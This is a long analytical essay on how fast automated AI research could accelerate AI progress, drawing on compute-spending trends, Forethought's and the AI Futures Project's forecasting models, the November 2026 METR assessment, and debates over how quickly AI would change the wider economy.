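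According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so revenue doubles about 1.2 times for every doubling of computing power. If that lasted, the revenue from each generation of chips could pay for a larger one. But the companies' software was also improving over this period, so extra chips alone would probably have raised revenue less.

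New chip designs also spread quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the H100 accounts for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 for most of it. Better designs can therefore dominate sales within about three years, which is fast for hardware but slow for software.

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital investments by nine large cloud companies, including four in China, will rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

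Even on that forecast, the stock of chips would grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If spending roughly doubles while the computing power it buys grows 2.5-fold, each dollar buys about 20% more than the year before. If spending then rose 60% in 2027, it would buy about 1.9 times as much new computing power as in 2026. The stock, which tripled in 2025, would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.2-fold in 2027.

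This projection is rough, since the nine companies also pay for buildings and for computers that do not run AI. It may be too high, because EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the expected rise to higher component prices. But supply can still rise quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google's TPU line doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

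### Power, factories and finance

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, which The Decoder compares to twice New York City's consumption. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

More efficient chips reduce the electricity needed for each computation, but not enough to stop total demand from rising. OpenAI had to triple its electricity capacity each year to quadruple its computing capacity, so each unit of electricity supported about a third more computation than the year before. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year with the same annual gain in efficiency, it would need about 66 gigawatts by early 2029.

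Chip factories take years to build, longer than data centres, so the supply of chips in 2028 depends largely on decisions manufacturers have already made. If demand rises faster than they expected, some of the extra spending will raise prices instead of buying more chips.

Finance may become a limit even sooner. The credit-rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, to spend more cash on operations and investment than they bring in during both 2026 and 2027. It expects them to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings, so their spending depends more on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI.

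Potlogea and Ho report that GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, supports much larger investments in AI than companies were making in mid-2025, because there is so much to gain if AI can do most human work. But this also makes investment fragile. If investors came to think full automation was ten years further away, the same reasoning would justify spending much less now.

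### What happens to software if spending slows

If spending on chips slows, the effect on software progress depends on who does the research. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a rough idea of the effect when most researchers are human. Research effort there doubled about 1.7 times a year, with compute doubling 1.9 times and staff 1.2 times. With compute and staff weighted the same way, effort would double about once a year if compute grew half as fast, and only 0.4 times a year, about three quarters less than before, if compute stopped growing.

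In the standard growth equation, software progress would eventually slow by the same proportion, but not immediately. Existing chips would keep running experiments, and researchers would notice the slowdown only as improvements got harder to find.

Companies would also lose whatever progress depends on scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. A company that stayed at its present large scale would probably improve its algorithms at a rate between the two.

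A company could increase its research compute by moving chips from serving customers to research. In 2025, OpenAI used 44% of its compute to run finished models. Moving all of that to research would have raised its research compute by about 80%, equal to roughly half a year of recent growth. But a company could do this only once, and it would give up the revenue that pays for new chips.

Under full automation, software progress depends on chip growth in a simple way unless r is above 1. If the AI workforce grows with both software efficiency and the number of chips, and λ and β stay constant, the standard equation leads to

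growth rate of software = growth rate of chips × r ÷ (1 − r).

Software efficiency would double as often as the stock of chips if r were 0.5, and four times as often if r were 0.8. A feedback loop that cannot sustain acceleration can therefore still greatly amplify the effect of buying more chips, but the rate of software progress would eventually halve if chip growth halved.

Allowing for experiments gives a similar result. Suppose experiments have a weight of two thirds in research and better software does not reduce the compute they need. With r at 1.39, software efficiency would double about 2.6 times for every doubling of the stock of chips. It would double every three and a half months if the stock of chips doubled every nine months, and every seven months if the stock took 18 months to double.

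Only a self-sustaining software loop would break this link. A cut in spending would then delay the acceleration without ending it. Forethought also describes an intermediate case in which software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further acceleration has to wait for better chips and new factories. Even that rise could restore spending, because the same chips could suddenly do far more work that customers would pay for.

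## Forecasts of the length of the acceleration, from months to decades

A forecast such as "superintelligence by 2035" depends on both when AI will automate AI research and how long it will then take to reach AI far beyond human experts. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date but disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. One might expect automation in 2034 and an explosion that lasts a year, while the other expects automation in 2028 and then seven years of fairly ordinary progress.

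Forecasters also use different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines four that several others have adopted:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, so it fully automates AI research.
- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work.
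- A superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, again in almost every kind of mental work.

Many forecasts changed in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new dates. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responded to the same assessment. That month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much slower forecasts, from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute carried out in spring 2026.

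| Forecast | Date | Method | When AI automates AI research | When AI far exceeds experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | August 2025 | Simulation that starts at full automation | No date | About 60% chance of three years' progress within one year, 20% chance of ten |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Model plus judgement | Coding in 2032 (median) | Superintelligence within a year of automated coding: 30%; within three years: 60% |
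| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Extrapolations and an updated model | Probably 2027 | 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Extrapolation of compounding acceleration | Not separated | Superintelligence within a year |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Judgement | Somewhat under 50% in 2027, probably by the end of 2028 | Soon afterwards |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Forecasting group's estimate | Not separated | Superhuman AI in about 2028 |
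| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Survey | Not separated | Artificial general intelligence in 2050 (median) |

### A simulation of progress after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought addresses only the second question. It starts when a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The simulation assumes that the company then gets no more chips and never pauses to let people check the work.

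The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. A doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or four times a year, and that it accounts for half of all AI progress. Software alone therefore has to double eight times to match a normal year of AI progress.

Davidson and Houlden's first input is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. One estimate comes from a formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.5. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by only 2.8, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The two effects together make progress about 15 times faster. Davidson and Houlden use a lower estimate,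 with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

The second input is *r*, which here describes the returns to research labour alone, with a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
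|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easiest ideas at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Progress before full automation uses up some of the remaining gains | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large adjustments cancel, and several of them are little more than guesses. The simulation therefore allows *r* to start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a roughly 60% chance that it is above 1.

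### How far software is from its limits

The third input is how much room software has left to improve. Forethought estimates this by comparing AI with human learning. Training the first AI system that can automate research might take 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for error in these estimates, AI could become between 100 and a million times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person.

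Human learning is probably far from the limit too. Davidson and Houlden guess how much each of several changes could improve on it.

| Change | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only what is relevant | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
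| Combining the genetic advantages of different people | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplying the low guesses gives an improvement of about 7,300-fold, and multiplying the high ones gives 90 trillion-fold. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten billion-fold because some gains may appear in the table twice. With the gap between AI and human learning included, software could improve by between a million-fold and ten thousand trillion-fold. That equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

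The largest item applies a rule for training language models to the brain. That rule implies that the brain has far too little data for its roughly 10¹⁴ connections, since it gets only about 10⁹ moments of experience in 30 years, but brains may follow a quite different rule. The total is also far beyond anything researchers have achieved. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden could find was about a hundredfold in three years.

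In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so it stays high for longer if the limit is further away. This steady decline is another guess, since research could get much harder long before software reached its limit, or stay productive until just before it.

### Which input matters most

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years of progress did. In 41% of runs, three years of progress happened within four months. In a version that starts with today's partly automated research, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but that version also used more favourable values for *r* and the limit.

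With the median inputs, the first doubling takes 11 days. Progress speeds up for about 15 doublings, then slows as *r* falls below 1. The first year contains about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of AI progress. The table uses Forethought's equations and changes one input at a time.

| Input (median) | Low value | Progress in the first year | High value | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
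| *r* (1.2) | 0.4 | 1.0 years | 3.6 | 11 years, the limit |
| Initial speed-up (8) | 2 | 1.1 years | 32 | 6.7 years |
| Distance to the limit (11 years of progress) | 6 years | 3.4 years | 16 years | 5.2 years |
| Exponent on the number of researchers (0.3) | 0.15 | 4.3 years | 0.6 | 4.5 years |

The result depends most on *r*, then on the initial speed-up. The limit matters less in the first year but determines how far progress can eventually go. With *r* at 0.4, the initial burst fades so quickly that the year brings no more progress than a normal one, despite 900 times as much research labour.

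### Coding first, then research judgement

The AI Futures Project tries to answer both questions with one model. The model's first stage predicts when an automated coder will arrive. The December 2025 version extends the trend in METR's time horizon to a length that the forecasters think corresponds to automated coding. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

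The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. To reach that point after automating coding, AI still needs what the project calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage is short if AI already has good research taste when it automates coding, if that taste improves quickly, or if faster coding greatly speeds up research.

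In the third stage, AI does all the research. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better judgement still helps because the company learns more from each experiment. If judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with fixed chips. Otherwise the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more chips. Runs of the model range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that fades.

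Forethought's simulation relies mainly on past gains in efficiency, whereas this model relies on how quickly judgement improves and also lets the stock of chips grow. Neither approach has much data for the period after full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, trusts the model's forecast of the speed of takeoff less than its forecast of when takeoff starts.

His colleague Eli Lifland used his own judgement to adjust the model's estimates of how quickly AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence. He raised the chance of this taking under a year from 26% to 30%, and the chance of it taking under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy.

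### From AI 2027 to the latest dates

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research and an intelligence explosion follows in 2027. Kokotajlo considered that the most likely year, but his median at publication was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) argues that newspapers made the change in the forecasts look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. Every row of the table except the last uses medians for top-expert-dominating AI.

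| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events were slower than the scenario; early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

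The longer forecast of December 2025 came more from a change in method than from new evidence. In the project's new model, full automation of coding came three to five years later than in the old one, largely because of an assumption that AI would speed up research less before then. Evidence from 2025 also suggested later automation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

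By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. If automated coding were ten doublings away, that change alone would bring it 15 months closer. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

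The forecast dates barely changed in August, when Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

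They then tried several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to the speed-up gives July or December 2027.
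- Keeping only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, and some rely on what its staff say about their productivity. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors.

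### Doubts about 2027

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that an acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about the first question only. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from outside AI research to match experts in other fields, and METR did not study that step.

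He also thinks Anthropic probably increased its compute for experiments faster than usual. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. He calculates that if that compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times faster with no additional help from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a big part of the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

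Tadepalli's other main doubt is about how much AI speeds up the staff's work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. Tadepalli had used a figure of seven to explain METR's estimate, but he now points out that if seven were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison understates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is hard to reconcile with a speed-up of seven times.

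Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should have shortened but thinks some people are overreacting. He argues that much of the evidence was available months earlier, so some of November's large revisions were late corrections.

### The case for decades

Ege Erdil, then writing for Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to automate all the work people can do remotely, because it still lacked many of the abilities this work requires, such as staying on track through a long project. He expected those abilities to need much more computing power, and he doubted that the supply of chips could keep growing as fast as it had been for long. According to Forethought, he and Matthew Barnett also doubted that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back such an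 explosion.

The argument about missing abilities now looks weaker, at least for software, because time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Growth in the supply of chips has not slowed much yet, since the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Nobody has been able to test the argument about experiments, because no company has fully automated its research. Ho, at Epoch AI, still leans towards that argument.

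Forecasts based on computing power have also moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project notes that Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, had a median of 2050. A later model by Davidson gave 2040, but with newer figures for compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034 with its median inputs, much sooner than Erdil expected.

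Surveys of experts still give late dates. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone, so respondents may not have had settled views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting competitions, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

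When the survey began in April 2026, AI could do tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. AI would get there in early 2027 at one doubling every four months, or in autumn 2027 at the older rate of one every seven months. The experts' median therefore implies a sharp slowdown in a trend that had recently sped up.

Forecasts of slow AI progress have done badly over the past two years. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Epoch AI's earlier *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group with short timelines, half of whom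 expected human-level AI by 2030. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

These results are a good reason to distrust late dates for the automation of AI research. They provide much less evidence about what happens after that, because every prediction that Todd and Epoch AI could score was about a period when people still did much of the research.

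### Turning months into years

With the median inputs, Forethought's simulation fits three years of AI progress into about seven months. Changing a single input can greatly lengthen that time.

| Change | Time for three years of AI progress |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| Limit six years of progress away instead of 11 | 9 months |
| *r* starts at 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 27 months |
| Initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 | 29 months |
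| Limit one year of progress away | never, with software alone |

In the last row, which roughly matches Erdil and Barnett's tenfold limit, a year of progress takes about four months and then software stops improving. If *r* starts at 0.8 and the initial speed-up is only 2, three years of progress take almost nine years, which is slower than today's pace because the simulation allows no new chips.

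Much of the disagreement about *r* comes from the adjustment for experiments. Davidson and Houlden lower *r* from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing. Ho and Whitfill correct for the same problem by dividing *r* by three. If Davidson and Houlden used that correction and kept their other adjustments, *r* would start at about 0.5. Three years of progress would then take at least eight years instead of seven months, and new chips would provide most of it long before software alone could.

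The initial speed-up depends partly on the same question. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.5, so a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 15 times faster. With an exponent of one third, the same increase makes progress about six times faster.

The simulation also assumes that as AI gets better at AI research, it gets better at everything else at the usual rate. If other skills need data that AI companies can collect only slowly, as Tadepalli suggests they might, AI research could accelerate within months while AI took years longer to surpass experts in medicine or law. Someone who expects this could accept the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher and still expect top-expert-dominating AI in the 2030s.

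## From better AI to change in the world

Faster AI research would change the rest of the world only if AI also got better at other kinds of work and people then used it for that work. Either step could take much longer than the research.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which the rest of the economy needs. This distinction matters for the first step because the feedback loop runs only through narrow capability. AI research can therefore sustain its own acceleration, with *a* + (*b* × *c*) above 1, whatever happens to broad capability.

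Broad capability accelerates too only if better algorithms keep raising it strongly enough. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency now raises broad capability by some percentage, and let *h* be the percentage by which that effect changes with each further 1% gain. The condition for broad capability is then

*a* + (*b* × *c*) + *h* > 1.

In an invented case where *a* + (*b* × *c*) is 1.2 and *h* is −0.3, the sum is 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing at four times its initial rate, while broad capability is growing at half its initial rate.

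This could happen if extra computation alone can make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while other skills depend on data that AI companies lack. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. However, Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that *h* is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily as training compute has multiplied. That is weak evidence about broad capability, since the index combines benchmarks, which favour tasks with answers that are easy to check.

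They call the split a strong simplification. The real division is probably between work that is easy to check and work that is not. A narrow acceleration could therefore also reach mathematics, much of programming and perhaps computational chemistry, where it might lead to new materials, while messier fields could progress slowly.

### Why research fields would speed up by different amounts

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones, who worked on the bottleneck argument with Aghion, models how much AI speeds up research in a particular field. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress.

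Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.5 for the typical field. The study compared combinations of people, not of people and machines, so the figure may not apply to AI.

With σ at 0.5, his equation can take this form:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s₁ ÷ √k₁ + s₂ ÷ √k₂ + …)²

Each *s* is the share of research spending that goes to one kind of work, and the matching *k* is how many times cheaper AI makes that work. If AI doesn't affect a kind of work, its *k* is 1. The result is how much more progress each dollar of research buys.

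In Jones's main example, machines of all kinds do half the research tasks and account for a third of the spending. If they became infinitely good at those tasks, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, the limit would rise to 4 times, and if they took over 90%, it would rise to 225 times. For research to go ten times as fast, machines would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good they were at their tasks.

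Software and drug development are near opposite ends of this range. The spending shares in the following examples are invented.

Suppose 90% of a software project's budget pays for designing, writing and testing code, and 10% pays for finding out what users need. If AI does the first part at a hundredth of the cost, progress per dollar rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1)² ≈ 28.

Now suppose 30% of a drug company's research budget pays for choosing targets, designing molecules and analysing results. The other 70% pays for laboratory work and trials on patients. If AI makes the first part a hundred times cheaper, the speed-up is

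1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ 10 + 0.7)² ≈ 1.9.

Even if AI did the first part for nothing, the figure would rise only to 2.0.

AI can help drug development more by choosing better candidates. If twice as many of the drugs entering trials work, each dollar spent on trials produces twice as many approved drugs. Setting *k* to 2 for the 70% and 100 for the rest raises the speed-up from 1.9 to 3.6.

But these figures measure how many drugs each dollar produces, not how soon patients get them. If design takes three years and trials take seven, instant design shortens the wait from ten years to seven. A software company can release an improved program the day it is ready, whereas a drug that AI designed in 2027 would reach patients in 2034. Shortening the trials would require other advances, such as an early measurement that reliably predicts whether a treatment works and that regulators would accept.

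Past tools support Jones's view that bottlenecks are strong. The AI system AlphaFold radically improved predictions of protein shapes, but Jones argues that such advances do not by themselves speed up drug design very much. Economists' computers take a minute to do calculations that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed thousands of times faster. Each of these tools took over only a narrow set of tasks, though. An AI system that could take over most of a researcher's tasks would remove many bottlenecks at once, which in Jones's model matters far more than excelling at a few tasks.

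### From faster research to economic growth

Jones points out that the economy has bottlenecks of its own, because people need food, housing and medical care as well as software. With σ at 0.5, if half of the economy became ten times as productive and the other half did not change, total output would rise only about 2.3-fold. So even if research in some fields became far faster, economic growth could depend mainly on the slow fields.

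Smaller accelerations would still matter. Jones calculates that if yearly productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would increase about 50-fold over 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

Growth could rise much more if AI and robots took over production as well as research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

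One version of their model shows how large the difference could be. When the number of workers is fixed, output eventually grows at

growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − capital's share of income),

where capital means machines, buildings and equipment. If technology improves by 1% a year and capital earns 33% of all income, output grows by about 1.5% a year. If machines can do all human work and natural resources earn the remaining 5%, capital's share rises to 95% and output grows by 20% a year. The jump comes from reinvestment, since extra output pays for machines that produce still more output without needing extra workers.

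This result also requires machines that can do physical work. If AI were superb at research but could not build or repair anything, it would produce many new designs, but people would still have to make most of the products.

### What had changed by late 2026

By November 2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. The wider economy had changed much less. In September, Cunningham and colleagues noted that AI's measured contribution to economic output was still small relative to its measured capabilities.

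A huge effect of AI on productivity would be hard to miss in national figures, but other changes in the economy could mask a moderate one. If AI made a fifth of employees 5% more productive over a year and did not affect anyone else, total productivity would rise by only about 1%. Productivity figures also leave out benefits that people don't pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the value people place on chatbots, beyond what they pay, is substantially larger than chatbot companies' revenues.

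Profits are a poor guide too, because competition can turn savings into lower prices, which benefits customers and leaves profits where they were.

The share of businesses that use AI measures how widely AI has spread but not how much work it does. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a company that has handed most of its programming to AI agents.

Executives do not expect a sudden change from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Executives know a lot about what slows down their own firms, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in three years.

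The survey also describes what businesses did with the AI they had, which was weaker than the best models of December 2026. Their answers about the past could have been much the same whether a sudden change was a year away or adoption would take decades.

### The argument that adoption takes decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

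"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes several stages between a new AI method and its effects. Invention produces a better model, and innovation turns the model into a useful product. People and companies then adopt the product, and finally adapt their habits, organisations and laws to it. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so faster invention does little to speed up adaptation. In one of the paper's examples, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took decades.

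The need for safety also slows adoption. Prospect magazine (2025) gives two examples from Narayanan and Kapoor. Hospitals have tested AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, but these often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer to develop than people expected because they had to learn to handle rare events, such as a box falling off a lorry.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Older data in Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference show that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

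The first of these examples also suggests that adoption can speed up quickly. According to the guide, use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The barrier was product design, which OpenAI could change in a single release. Laws and institutions are harder to change. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

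Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. Many limits on powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable model still needs a regulator's permission to prescribe drugs. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" something like that causes a sharp break with the past. Even then, he doubts that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

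### Whether AI could do the adopting

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. This is a good answer to doubts about AI's abilities, but a weaker one to an argument about whether people are allowed to use it, because a hospital may be forbidden to use an AI system however capable it is.

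A more direct reply is that AI workers could do much of the work of adopting AI. The Carnegie Endowment describes a prediction that advanced AI could act as a "drop-in remote worker". Companies usually have to train staff and change their procedures to benefit from new software. An AI worker that could read the company's manuals, attend its meetings and learn the job would need little more preparation than a new employee. It could also connect old computer systems, redesign procedures and prepare applications to regulators. If established companies were slow to use such workers, they could lose customers to new companies staffed with AI from the start.

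Better AI could remove some delays but not others. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, legal compliance, old computer systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition among the things that slow deployment. AI workers could probably speed up work on old computer systems a lot. They could also write legal arguments quickly, but a judge would still have to hear the case. Voters might become more hostile to AI if it spread faster. Work on physical equipment would have to wait for robots or people.

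AI companies face fewer of these barriers internally, because they can use a new model for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. If that internal use is enough to keep improving AI, slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI's effects on the world but not its development. The rest of the economy might then get far more capable AI all at once, and its experience with earlier models might be of little use.

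*Lab vs. Life*, an essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's work, asks whether companies can develop advanced AI without the outside world. Narayanan's slides suggest they can't. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. This is plausible for broad capability, since an AI system may need experience of real businesses to learn to run one. It is less plausible for a narrow capability such as AI research, because an AI company can generate the relevant experience in its own data centres.

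AI companies also need money, electricity and sites for data centres. Their own revenue can pay for more chips before most businesses have adopted AI, but they need the public to tolerate new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company could get by without new sites for a while if it had a strong software loop, but not if it depended on more chips.

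### Christiano's test

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may not stay gradual even if they start that way. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell slow change from fast. Change is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

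Even the "slow" version would be far faster than any growth the world economy has ever achieved. The economy now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Christiano expected the slow version because he thought someone would build very powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI, and that the earlier AI would already speed up growth a great deal.

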